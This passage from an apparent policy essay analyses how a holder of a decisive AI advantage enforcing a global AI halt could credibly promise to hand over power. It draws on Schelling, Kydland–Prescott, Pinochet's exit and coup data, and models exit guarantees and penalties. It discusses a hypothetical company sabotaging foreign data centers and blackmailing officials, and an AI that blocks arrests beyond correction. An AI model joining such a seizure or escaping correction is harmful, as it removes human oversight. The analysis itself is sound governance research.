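Different ways of combining a date and a condition protect against different mistakes. If the mandate ends when the date arrives or the judge certifies success, whichever comes first, the judge can't make it permanent. In the worked example, a twenty-year limit of this kind would still end the halt too early in about one case in seven. If the mandate ends only after the date has passed *and* the judge has certified success, nobody can rush the judge in the first years, but a judge who never certifies success can still make the mandate permanent. Finke instead uses a date to force the members to write the condition.

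It is probably better to set a date for the end of the holder's term and a condition for the end of the halt. For example, the holder might have to hand over enforcement after eight years, whatever the state of safety research, while the halt continued until a judge certified that it could end. William MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AI project likewise has an interim term. If the date turned out to be too early, a new enforcer would take over without restarting the AI race. The holder would also have less reason to exaggerate the danger, since doing so wouldn't keep it in power. This depends on having a recipient that can enforce the halt by the eighth year. Without one, the date is as dangerous as any other fixed date.

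The holder shouldn't judge whether the condition for ending the halt has been met, for the same reason that the Romans didn't let a dictator declare the emergency. Nor should the judge be a body whose staff will lose their jobs when the halt ends. Even an honest judge will tend to be slow, because it will be blamed if it certifies success and a catastrophe follows, but hardly anyone will blame it for another year of delay. The mandate could counter this by requiring the judge to explain each refusal in public and state what evidence would change its mind. It should also prevent the judge from adding new requirements after researchers meet the existing ones, unless it can point to a previously unknown danger.

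Finke's difficulty with the expert council suggests dividing the decision between experts and a political body. The experts could estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the halt ended. The political body could decide whether that risk was acceptable, since experts have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. It would have to include countries that are under the halt but had no part in starting it, because they lose the benefits of AI for as long as it lasts. It also shouldn't need unanimity, or any one member could keep the halt going for its own reasons, as each party in Bosnia can with the property law.

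Using more than one expert panel would reduce some errors and increase others. Suppose two panels each have the same chances as the judge in the worked example, 20 percent of recognizing success at a review and 2 percent of certifying it wrongly, and their errors are independent. If either panel can end the halt, they take fewer than three reviews on average to recognize success, but the chance of ending the halt too early rises from 16 to 27 percent. If both have to agree, that chance falls below half a percent, but recognizing success takes 25 reviews on average. Real panels would read the same papers and make many of the same mistakes, so a second panel would change less than these figures suggest.

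Wrongly ending the halt could be fatal, but wrongly replacing the holder usually wouldn't be if the replacement was competent, so the two decisions can have different rules. Lifting the halt might require both panels to agree, while either panel could bring the handover forward by finding that the holder was abusing its power.

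## Why promises weaken once the promiser is dominant

Suppose a mandate requires the holder to hand over enforcement after eight years. The holder accepts this at the start, while it still needs other governments to share their chip records and not to resist. By the eighth year it may need nothing from them. Governments deciding whether to cooperate therefore have to consider whether the holder will still want to hand over enforcement by then, and what anyone could do if it refused.

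A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. Even a sincere promise may not be credible, because the promiser may later have good reasons to break it.

### Binding oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) why people may want to limit their own freedom to act. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right helps a company borrow, because lenders who couldn't sue would have no remedy if it didn't pay. Schelling's harsher example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have good reason to talk. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess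 to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

A holder with a decisive strategic advantage has much the same problem as the prisoner. It may badly want others to trust it, if only so that they don't attack before it becomes dominant, but afterwards nobody will be able to sue it.

Penalties also fail if whoever is supposed to collect them can be persuaded not to. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or find the third party and pay a small sum to cancel the bet. A holder that had promised to forfeit something to a council of states could similarly try to bribe or frighten the council into waiving the penalty.

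Schelling also recommends dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does, both may be tempted to cheat. If they give a little at a time, neither risks more than one small contribution. This works as long as each still wants the other to continue, but a dominant holder of power may not want anything more from anyone.

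### Good intentions and changing plans

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a promise can fail even if the person making it wants what is best for everyone. The Nobel committee's background paper for their 2004 prize calls this a time consistency problem, meaning that the best plan at the start may not be the best plan later.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want anybody to live on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams there, but people know it will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. The government does the best thing available at each point, yet it ends up with houses it didn't want and dams it has to pay for. Patents are similar, because society would benefit from letting everybody copy an invention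 once it exists, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in these examples consider the whole future whenever they decide. But nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of them affected earlier choices. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem because the government would no longer have to choose between building dams and letting families be flooded.

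A well-meaning holder would face the same problem. At the start, its promise to leave after eight years persuades other governments to cooperate. By the eighth year, the holder has already benefited from that cooperation. If it thinks it can run the halt even slightly more safely than the recipient could, staying will seem best for everyone, including the governments it made the promise to. Those governments can foresee this, so they may not cooperate in the first place.

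### How the English Crown became able to promise

The standard historical example is seventeenth-century England. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how James I borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for the next several years and didn't get their money back until 1628.

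Kings had some reason to treat lenders well, since they would want to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that this wasn't enough in a crisis. A king who might lose his throne in a war this year cares little about the interest rate he will pay in ten years, so he takes the money. A ruler can in principle earn trust just by behaving responsibly, but North and Weingast say this has very rarely happened.

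In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II, and Parliament gave the Crown to William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges for displeasing it. Parliament represented many of the Crown's wealthy creditors. In return, Parliament provided enough tax revenue that the Crown had less need to default. The Crown also risked being removed if it broke the arrangement, since its opponents had dethroned two kings in about forty years. North and Weingast think the Crown would probably have won the struggle with a standing army.

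Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. On this account, lenders lent the Crown far more money because it had become less able to cheat them.

Other historians doubt this reading. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. The rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, argue that the important changes came from a shift in the actual balance of power, not from rewritten rules. They think the Revolution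 helped the economy because party ministries, mostly Whig ones with a program of modernization, replaced the king's private advisers in setting policy. Cox (2012), however, points to things that did change sharply after the Revolution, in ways that arguably promoted growth.

If Sussman and Yafeh are right, outsiders may take decades to trust even good institutions, which is longer than most people would want a holder to stay. If Pincus and Robinson are right, the Revolution is a poor example of a government solving a commitment problem, and a holder's written promises should count for even less. North and Weingast are more optimistic about rules, but the rules they describe also depended on Parliament's ability to remove a king. None of these accounts shows lenders coming to trust a king whom nobody could remove.

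### A penalty that shrinks

A simple model shows what happens when the promiser outgrows the people it made the promise to. Suppose that keeping power is worth 100 to the holder and stepping down is worth 40. If the holder breaks its promise, outsiders can impose a penalty of 80 through sanctions, sabotage or a refusal to trade. Once the holder is strong, they can impose only a share *s* of that penalty. The holder will step down only if

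40 ≥ 100 − 80*s*,

so *s* must be at least 0.75.

| Share of the penalty outsiders can still impose (*s*) | Value of staying | Value of stepping down | Does the holder leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 40 | 40 | Just barely |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | No |
| 0.1 | 92 | 40 | No |

When *s* is 0.1, the penalty lowers the holder's payoff by only 8. Outsiders would have to threaten a penalty with a full value of 600 to make it leave, of which they could impose 60. Even a sincere promise made when *s* was 1 gives the holder no reason to leave when *s* is 0.1.

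Outsiders can work this out in advance. If *s* starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each year, the holder would still leave after two years, when *s* is 0.8, but not after three, when it is 0.7. Outsiders could then believe a promise to leave after two years but not one to leave after eight, even if the same people made both. This is a reason to prefer a short term, though a short term gives the recipient less time to prepare.

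The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things that could change the result. People have consciences, so having to break a promise may lower the value of staying. When *s* is 0.1, it would have to lower that value by at least 52 to make the holder leave. The holder is also a group of people, and engineers or soldiers who would get little of the 100 might refuse to help their leaders stay. Their refusal wouldn't weaken just because foreign governments had. Outsiders could also make leaving more attractive by offering trade, scientific cooperation or honors, but they would have to raise its value from 40 to 92, and a dominant holder might be able to take most of these anyway. Finally, fear of punishment may be one reason stepping down is worth only 40, and outsiders could perhaps reduce that fear.

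### Costly signals

Patell and Guest study a closely related promise. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them, so that they have less reason to attack before it gets one. In the simplest version of their model, even an aggressive state keeps its word if the cost of breaking it at least equals the gain. In the example above, the gain is 60 and the cost is 80*s*.

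Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that today's evidence and incentives may mean little once a state is dominant. A government that behaves well while others can hurt it may behave differently when they can't, and a fine that seems enormous now may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. The *type shift problem* is that the state's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because the current ones start to want things they had never thought possible.

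Even a small chance that a state's intentions will turn bad can ruin its promise. In their model, a rival that believes the state's current intentions are good will still attack first if the chance of them turning bad is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being destroyed. If the rival would lose 10 in a war and 100 if destroyed, it will attack when that chance is above 10 percent.

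A *costly signal* is an action that is expensive enough to tell others something about a state's intentions, or to change what the state will want to do later. Patell and Guest adopt a division into four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When does the state pay? | Does keeping the promise save it money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it never pays | Disgrace for breaking a public promise |
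| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets some or all of it back | A deposit that it forfeits by breaking its word |

Troops and bases can show that a state is ready to fight, but they are poor evidence of restraint because an aggressive state would pay for them too. Suppose either kind of state would lose 30 in a war now, and dominating its rivals later would be worth 60 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. If the United States has to give up 20 to reassure its rivals and avoid the war, a restrained government will do so because it would lose more by fighting. An aggressive government will do the same because it still comes out ahead by 40. If the amount rises to 35, the restrained government would prefer war, but the aggressive one would still come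 out ahead by 25, and it would prefer giving up any amount below 90 to fighting. There is no amount that only the restrained government would give up, so the sacrifice can't show rivals that a government is restrained. Installment costs have the same defect.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work differently, because they make the state lose by breaking its promise. If the loss is large enough, even an aggressive state will keep its word, so rivals don't need to know whether the state is aggressive.

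Governments usually tie their hands by making a public promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if America gained from it. Other countries normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer care how they treat it. It might still be reluctant to rule the world as a tyrant when it could prosper without doing so, but that reluctance is probably too weak. They think reducible costs are more promising because these don't depend on anyone's disapproval.

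### Deposits and automatic losses

One reducible cost is an *escrow*, in which the state deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it breaks its promise. One of three problems Patell and Guest see with this is that if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait for that date and attack the next day. They suggest depositing AI chips permanently in a country that America doesn't control. America could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its word.

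The deposit also has to be large enough. A sum that Congress would agree to hand over today might be negligible to a country with very advanced AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A state able to destroy its rivals could probably also steal its deposit back. The third party could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike its rivals and the deposit at the same time. That would be harder, but the state might still manage it.

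Under *automatic degradation*, a state that breaks its promise loses assets without anyone having to decide to punish it. For example, a switch could cut power to military data centers if sensors detected that the United States had attacked first. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned. But enforcement still depended on governments, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions.

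A switch would not need governments to enforce it, but a rival could trigger it with fake evidence of an attack and shut down America's defenses. An override would protect against false alarms but would also let a dominant state escape the penalty. The state might also build new data centers without a switch, though replacing the old ones would be expensive. Patell and Guest call both mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

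### From promising not to attack to promising to leave

A promise to leave power is in some ways harder to believe than a promise not to destroy rivals. A state that holds back from attacking keeps its weapons, wealth and government, but a holder that leaves gives up the power that protects it. The restrained state in Patell and Guest's model also gains nothing by breaking its promise. By staying, a decent holder might gain something it cares about a great deal, the assurance that people it trusts are still running the halt, so keeping aggressive people out of the job would not be enough.

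In other ways, leaving is the easier promise, because the holder has to do it only once. A state that promises not to attack must keep that promise forever, and its rivals can never be sure that the danger is over. If the holder can't recover its power before others could stop it, nobody has to trust its intentions after it leaves. Outsiders would also know when to check that it had left, although they might miss a hidden copy of the AI.

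A handover would also give an escrow a natural end. The third party could return the deposit once inspectors had confirmed that the holder no longer had the power. The deposit couldn't consist of chips, though, because they are part of the power the holder surrenders and would have to stay with the recipient.

Automatic degradation is more dangerous here than in the case Patell and Guest consider. If a missed deadline cut the power to the data centers that enforce the halt, the AI race could resume, and everyone would suffer for the holder's broken promise. Other governments might then beg for the power not to be cut. Schelling noted that when carrying out a threat would hurt both sides, both will look for a way to avoid it. The assets at risk should therefore be ones the halt doesn't depend on, such as the holder's money or its commercial AI business, but a holder that controls the world's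 most powerful AI may hardly miss them.

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the option of breaking the promise instead of only deterring it. One example is AI systems that refuse to help with an attack.

### When dominance is uncertain or incomplete

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about situations in which rivals are unsure of the outcome. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 40 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that it would then destroy the rival. The overall risk is 12 percent, just above the 10 percent the rival will tolerate. If diplomacy and a few costly signals lower the 60 percent to 45, the overall risk falls to 9 percent and the rival doesn't attack, even though it still thinks a dominant United States might well destroy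 it.

This would help a future holder before the intervention, but much less afterwards. A halt that works everywhere proves that the power exists and shows who has it. Others also can't count on catching up, since the halt is meant to prevent that.

But the holder may be unsure of its own strength. In the penalty model, suppose it doesn't know whether outsiders can still impose the full penalty or only a tenth of it. It will leave only if it thinks there is at least a 72 percent chance that they can impose the full penalty. Moderate doubt about its own dominance therefore won't make it leave, but outsiders have a reason to keep some of their capabilities secret.

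The best hope for keeping the promise credible is probably that the holder's dominance is partial. If most states accept the halt voluntarily, the holder needs only enough power to stop the few that don't. It could leave the others in control of things it depends on, such as chip factories, electricity or some of its data centers, and *s* might then stay above 0.75 for years. But a holder that wants to keep its promise credible has to stay dependent on these states, even when independence would make the halt more secure.

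### Can good character carry the promise?

When outsiders can't punish the holder of power, its leaders' character may be the main thing left to make it keep its promises. Character sometimes restrains people with great power. It seems to have restrained the Roman dictators before Sulla, although other officials were also watching them.

However, the holder would need an unusual leader, one who will keep a promise even when convinced that breaking it would be better for the world. Someone who took part in the intervention because so much was at stake may be especially likely to decide that the eight-year limit was a mistake. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain government has the same problem. Nobody believes its announcement that it won't protect houses built on the plain, because a benevolent government would protect them once they were there.

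Such a person would also be hard to recognize. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but they think this might be weak on its own, because neither those appointing them nor foreign governments can easily tell how deep the restraint goes. The record also comes from a time when other people could stop or punish the official. And the leader who makes the promise may not be the one who has to keep it. If a trustworthy leadership has a 5 percent chance each year of being replaced or corrupted, the chance of that happening within eight years is about one in three.

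A leader's good character is probably more useful before they become dominant. A leader who expects to be tempted later can hand over the means of staying in power while others are still strong enough to keep them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some agreements to share power are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has no reason to share. An early agreement settles the terms, but the winner will still be tempted to ignore them. The two countries would therefore have to exchange something the winner can't do without, such as control over part of its chip supply, before either knows who will win.

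## Exit guarantees and the fear of stepping down

Rulers sometimes keep power after they have stopped wanting it, because giving it up is dangerous. A successor may prosecute them, their enemies may take revenge, and they may lose their property. The people who served them may also face trials that the former rulers can no longer stop. An *exit guarantee* is an assurance of safety, liberty or property to a ruler who steps down. The leaders of a holder that had sabotaged other countries' data centers would have all these fears, so a mandate that specifies when they must leave should probably also specify what happens to them afterwards.

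### What happens to former rulers

The danger depends heavily on how a ruler leaves. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on 2,130 leaders who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, including what happened to them in the year after they lost it. Of those who left according to their country's rules, for example by retiring or losing an election, 92 percent went unpunished. Of those who lost power through coups, revolts and other breaches of the rules, only 20 percent went unpunished. Another 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison, and 18 percent were killed by their opponents.

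The 92 percent figure is a poor guide to what happens to dictators who resign, because many of the leaders in that group were elected politicians with little to fear. *Accountable for what?* (Escribà-Folch, 2013) looked only at dictators and found that 47 percent of those who lost power between 1946 and 2004 ended up dead, in prison or in exile. Personalist rulers, who govern through their own followers without regular procedures for succession, were the most likely to die or flee. A holder run by a single founder would be more like these rulers than like a ruling party that changes its leader every few years.

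Successors may punish a former ruler out of fear as well as anger. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* summarizes the political scientist Alexandre Debs's argument that military dictators can't credibly promise not to return by force, because they are good at using it. Autocratic successors killed 28 of the 203 military dictators in Debs's data. A former holder would have a similar problem, because it couldn't prove that it had deleted its last copy of the AI. Good inspections would therefore protect those who had stepped down as well as everyone else.

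### What a guarantee is worth

The penalty model for a dominant holder valued stepping down at 40. Suppose that this is the value of a *safe* retirement, and that punishment is worth −200. If the chance of punishment is *p*, stepping down is worth

40(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 40 − 240*p*.

At a 30 percent chance of punishment, that comes to −32, and at 5 percent it comes to 28. Rulers who are tired of power and would get nothing more from keeping it will therefore stay at 30 percent, leave at 5 percent, and be indifferent at one in six.

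Most rulers benefit from power, but staying also has risks. Suppose that keeping power safely is again worth 100 and that an overthrown ruler has an 80 percent chance of punishment, as in Goemans's data. If the chance of overthrow is *q*, staying is worth 100 − 252*q*.

| Chance of punishment after stepping down | Value of stepping down | Chance of overthrow above which leaving is better |
|---|---|---|
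| 0% | 40 | 24% |
| 5% | 28 | 29% |
| 15% | 4 | 38% |
| 30% | −32 | 52% |

In the last row, the ruler will hang on even if the chance of overthrow is 50%. Goemans found similar behavior in earlier work on the First World War, in which German and Russian leaders kept fighting after they realized they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them after a defeat.

A holder with a decisive strategic advantage has almost no chance of being overthrown, so staying is worth nearly 100 to it and even a perfect guarantee won't make it leave. The guarantee matters only if the holder already has another reason to leave, such as a conscience or dependence on other states. If outsiders can still impose the full penalty, staying is worth only 20, and the holder will leave if its chance of being punished after leaving is below about 8 percent. At 10 percent it will stay, even though outsiders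 have as much power over it as before.

### Constitutions that outlast their authors

Some dictators have lowered their risk of punishment by writing the rules for the democracy that replaced them. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) examined 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 of them, the new democracy kept a constitution from the dictatorship. The last dictator suffered exile or prison in five of those 54 (9 percent), and exile, prison or death in 14 of the other 59 (24 percent). The paper gives these shares as 4 and 12 percent because it divides by all 113 transitions.

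The gap of about 15 percentage points remained when Albertus and Menaldo controlled for factors such as the dictator's time in office, the country's wealth and its wars. A more serious doubt is that a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may be strong enough to stay safe without one. They tried to address this by using the strength of the state and of its legislature to predict which dictators would leave a constitution behind. But a strong state might also protect a former ruler directly, so some doubt remains.

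These constitutions usually give the old elite extra seats, vetoes or a powerful army. Democrats often put up with these protections because changing them takes a broad coalition, and because ignoring one clause makes the others easier to ignore. Former officials and officers can also treat a breach of the constitution as a clear signal to resist together. South Africa's 1993 constitution gave the outgoing ruling party a place in government until 1999 and protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants.

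### Chile

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in September 1973 as the leading member of a junta of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. The regime murdered close to 3,000 people. By 1980 it controlled the country and faced no crisis, yet it wrote a constitution. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) suggests that the officers wanted to protect their economic program from any future left-wing government, gain legitimacy at home and abroad, and satisfy a country used to running its affairs by law. In September 1980, with political parties banned and no electoral roll, the regime announced that 67 percent of voters had approved the text.

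Pinochet had wanted a sixteen-year term, but the constitution gave him eight years from March 1981. Before that term ended, the four commanders would nominate one candidate for the next eight years, and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected the candidate, Pinochet would stay for one more year and hold open elections.

The commanders nominated Pinochet, and on 5 October 1988 he lost the vote by about 55 percent to 43. The head of the air force told reporters that night that the opposition had won, and by his own account he refused to sign a decree giving Pinochet emergency powers. Pinochet held the elections on schedule, and Patricio Aylwin, an opponent, became president in March 1990. Montes and Vial count the regime's own constitutional timetable among the reasons it left power, because the timetable had limited the officers' options. The other commanders could also insist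 on the result at little risk to themselves, because the same constitution protected the armed forces even if their candidate lost.

Pinochet kept several protections. He remained commander of the army until March 1998. Under the constitution, the elected president couldn't remove him, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pinochet to Allow Vote on Reforms* reported in 1989. He then became a senator for life, with an immunity that only a court could lift. Human Rights Watch (2000) counted just two successful attempts to lift a Chilean politician's immunity in thirty-five years. An amnesty decree covered crimes committed between 1973 and 1978, the bloodiest part of his rule. FindLaw notes that he had also packed the Supreme Court with his appointees. The constitution also provided for nine unelected senators and a security council on which the military had a majority, though the regime and the opposition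 parties agreed in 1989 to weaken both.

The arrangement worked for most of the 1990s. The army helped sustain it by putting troops on alert in December 1990 and posting soldiers in combat dress near the presidential palace in May 1993. Both actions were partly a response to an investigation into army payments to Pinochet's son.

It began to fail at home as Pinochet's judges retired and some courts started to treat a disappearance as a kidnapping that continues until the victim's fate is known. According to Memoria y Justicia, the prevailing view in these cases was that the amnesty can't apply until then. Human Rights Watch records that in September 1998 the Supreme Court reopened one case on the ground that the Geneva Conventions applied to it. A month later, British police arrested Pinochet on a Spanish warrant while he was in London for medical treatment. He was 82 and had given up command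 of the army in March. According to FindLaw, he would most likely have remained safe if he had stayed in Chile. The September ruling makes this a little less certain, but nobody had yet come close to putting him on trial.

Britain's highest court ruled in March 1999 that Pinochet had no immunity from charges of torture committed after late 1988. The British government released him on health grounds a year later, after sixteen months under house arrest. After he returned to Chile, the Santiago Appeals Court voted 13 to 9 to lift his immunity, and the Supreme Court confirmed this by 14 to 6 in August 2000, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2002 the Supreme Court found him unfit for trial because of dementia, and he resigned his Senate seat. Later judges disagreed about his health and brought new cases. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Pinochet Watch no 60* reported that the Appeals Court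 lifted his immunity again, this time over his secret accounts at Riggs Bank in Washington. He died in December 2006 before any court had convicted him.

The guarantee served Pinochet fairly well. He left the presidency at 74, was safe for more than eight years and never went to prison. His subordinates did worse. Manuel Contreras, who ran his secret police, died in 2015 while serving sentences that added up to about 500 years, according to Global Issues' *Chile's Amnesty Law keeps Pinochet's legacy alive* (2015).

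Pinochet's case also exposes a weakness in the statistics. Albertus and Menaldo took their data on punishment from Archigos, a database described in *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009). It records only what happens to leaders in the first year after they lose office, to avoid counting punishment for later acts as punishment for their rule. Pinochet therefore counts as unpunished. Inherited constitutions may delay punishment more than they prevent it, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish delay from prevention.

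### Exile after 1998

Other rulers had reason to notice the arrest in London. Leaving the country used to be one of the best exit guarantees, because it put a ruler out of his successors' reach. Idi Amin of Uganda retired to Saudi Arabia, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii.

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), by the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, compares how often leaders went into exile before and after 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest and of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It found that before 1998, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile at virtually the same rate as other leaders. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so. Krcmaric's doctoral thesis, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), found that after 1998 civil conflicts also lasted significantly longer when such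 leaders were in power, and that leaders in general were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities.

Krcmaric thinks these effects have the same cause. The prospect of a trial abroad discourages a ruler from committing atrocities, but it gives a ruler who has already committed them a reason to keep fighting. This is plausible, though much else changed around the same time, including the loss of Cold War patrons who might have sheltered or restrained these rulers. Exile is also uncommon in any one year, so the factor of six is based on rather few cases.

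Charles Taylor's case shows why a ruler might distrust an offer of exile. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, whose president promised not to hand him over. Nigeria handed him over in 2006 under pressure from the United States and others, and an international court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison. A former ruler can offer his host very little, so other states don't need to press the host very hard to give him up.

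### The holder's position

Suppose a company enforced the halt by disabling data centers in twenty countries and blackmailing officials in some of them, and several patients died when a hospital lost its computers. Each country could bring its own charges. If each has a 2 percent chance of catching and convicting the company's leaders, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33 percent. Stepping down is then worth about −40. For the total risk to fall to 5 percent, each country's chance would have to be about 0.25 percent.

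National rulers mostly wrong their own people, so some other country usually has no grievance against them. But the halt applies to everyone, so even a country the company never attacked may resent years without the benefits of advanced AI. If the holder were a state, its leaders could at least stay at home under their own courts, provided their successors in government wanted to protect them.

The staff might have even more to fear, and Contreras's fate would not reassure them. Prosecutors can often identify who wrote a piece of malicious code more easily than who approved it, and a junior engineer has less to bargain with than a chief executive. If only the leaders have a guarantee, the engineers have a reason to prevent the handover, and they may be the ones able to do so.

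### Who enforces the guarantee?

Someone has to honor an exit guarantee after the holder of power steps down. If that falls to the successors, they can also revoke it, and later governments that never agreed to it may be eager to do so. If the holder keeps enough force to make them honor it, the holder hasn't given up its power.

For eight years, Pinochet no longer governed Chile but still commanded an army that could frighten the people who did. Such a middle position is much harder to arrange with advanced AI. A system able to protect a company's leaders from every angry government would have to be able to deter or defeat all of them, so the company could also use it to take back control of the halt. A weaker system might deter small countries but leave the leaders exposed to large ones, which would give the company a strong reason to improve it.

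It is safer for the former holder of power to keep votes than weapons. Albertus and Menaldo argue that outgoing elites need legal protections because their power to threaten a coup fades with time. The former holder could have a veto in the successor body only over the prosecution of its own people for acts within the mandate, with no control over the AI or the halt. The veto would work only while the member states obeyed the successor body, but the handover already depends on that.

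**Immunity in the founding treaty** would build on the same idea. Members may hesitate to abandon the treaty that gives them inspections and a vote, so the clause protecting the former holder could go there. The treaty could require unanimity to change the clause. It still wouldn't bind countries that hadn't joined, and a national amnesty gives little protection in foreign courts, as Pinochet's 1998 arrest in London showed. Members would have to promise not to prosecute or extradite the former holder, and to put pressure on any outside country that did.

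**Exile** has worked best when combined with a threat. Yahya Jammeh of Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. He flew to Equatorial Guinea the following January, after neighboring states had threatened to remove him by force (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2017, *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*). Nobody could threaten a dominant holder in this way. *I'll Be Back?* also presents evidence that exiled leaders increase instability in the countries they left. A company's founder living in a friendly country with cheap electricity and a few thousand chips would raise a similar concern.

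**A third-party guarantor** would have to be strong enough to resist pressure from the successors and have a lasting reason to do so. Nigeria had neither when it sheltered Charles Taylor. But a guarantor that could resist the whole world would need something like the holder's power. Several rival states might do better if each sheltered some of the former staff, since a government that surrendered its group could expect the others to retaliate. But it might suit all of them to break the promise at the same time.

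**An AI-enforced amnesty** in its strong form would have an AI stop anyone who tries to arrest the former leaders. This is another form of retained force, and nobody could correct the AI if it started protecting people from ordinary criminal charges. In a more modest version, the successors' AI would be built to refuse to help hunt down anyone the amnesty covers. That would remove the most frightening threat, an AI search of every camera and bank record on Earth. Police officers with a warrant could still arrest the former leaders, as they did Pinochet.

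None of these would eliminate the risk. In the model, the guarantee only has to keep the risk below some threshold, and a treaty clause, a limited veto and an AI that won't join the pursuit might together do that for a holder already inclined to leave.

### Rewarding the seizure of power

Many people will find it wrong to promise comfort and safety to those who forced their will on the world, and the victims would never see them tried. The promise might also encourage others, since a laboratory will be more tempted to act alone if it expects immunity afterwards.

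The usual reply is that refusing a guarantee can lead to more deaths than granting one. The Broker argued, in the case of Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi, that whatever ends the violence fastest should take precedence over bringing a few people to court. Goemans and colleagues offer weak support for leniency. Among 56 transitions to democracy since 1974, the new democracy was marginally more likely to collapse if the old autocrat had been punished, but this may be because unstable countries are more inclined to punish their former rulers. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whom they quote, advised new democracies not to prosecute, punish or forgive, and "above all" not to forget.

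This reply is strong only once a holder is in power, because a promise made in advance also affects who seizes power and how they behave. A treaty might therefore protect only holders commissioned by other states, and only for acts needed to enforce the halt, so that mass killing or theft would remain open to prosecution. This would preserve some of the deterrence that Krcmaric found. The treaty could also require a complete account of what the holder did, as in South Africa, where a commission granted amnesty to individuals who fully disclosed their political crimes. Victims would then at least learn the truth, and inspectors would learn where to look for hidden copies.

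If the holder stays past its deadline, it would be better to withdraw its immunity gradually than all at once, starting with protection of its property and honors and leaving personal safety until last. If losing all immunity at the deadline raised the chance of punishment from 5 to 30 percent, leaving on time would be worth 60 more than leaving late. But a holder that had already missed the deadline would then have a stronger reason never to leave.

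## Military rulers who promised a date for leaving

Officers who seize a government often announce within hours that they will soon give it back. They are the closest thing to a large sample of people who took power in the name of an emergency and promised to leave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. Many of the plotters made no such promise, but enough did to show how these promises usually turn out.

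### Promissory coups

Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) defines a *promissory coup* as one whose leaders present the removal of an elected government as a defense of democracy, and publicly promise to hold elections and restore democracy as soon as possible. About a third of successful coups against democracies during the Cold War came with such a promise. From the end of the Cold War to 2014, 11 out of 13 did, according to Bermeo's supplementary list of coups. The list classifies coups by the plotters' first formal statement, so it can't be used to tell which promises were sincere.

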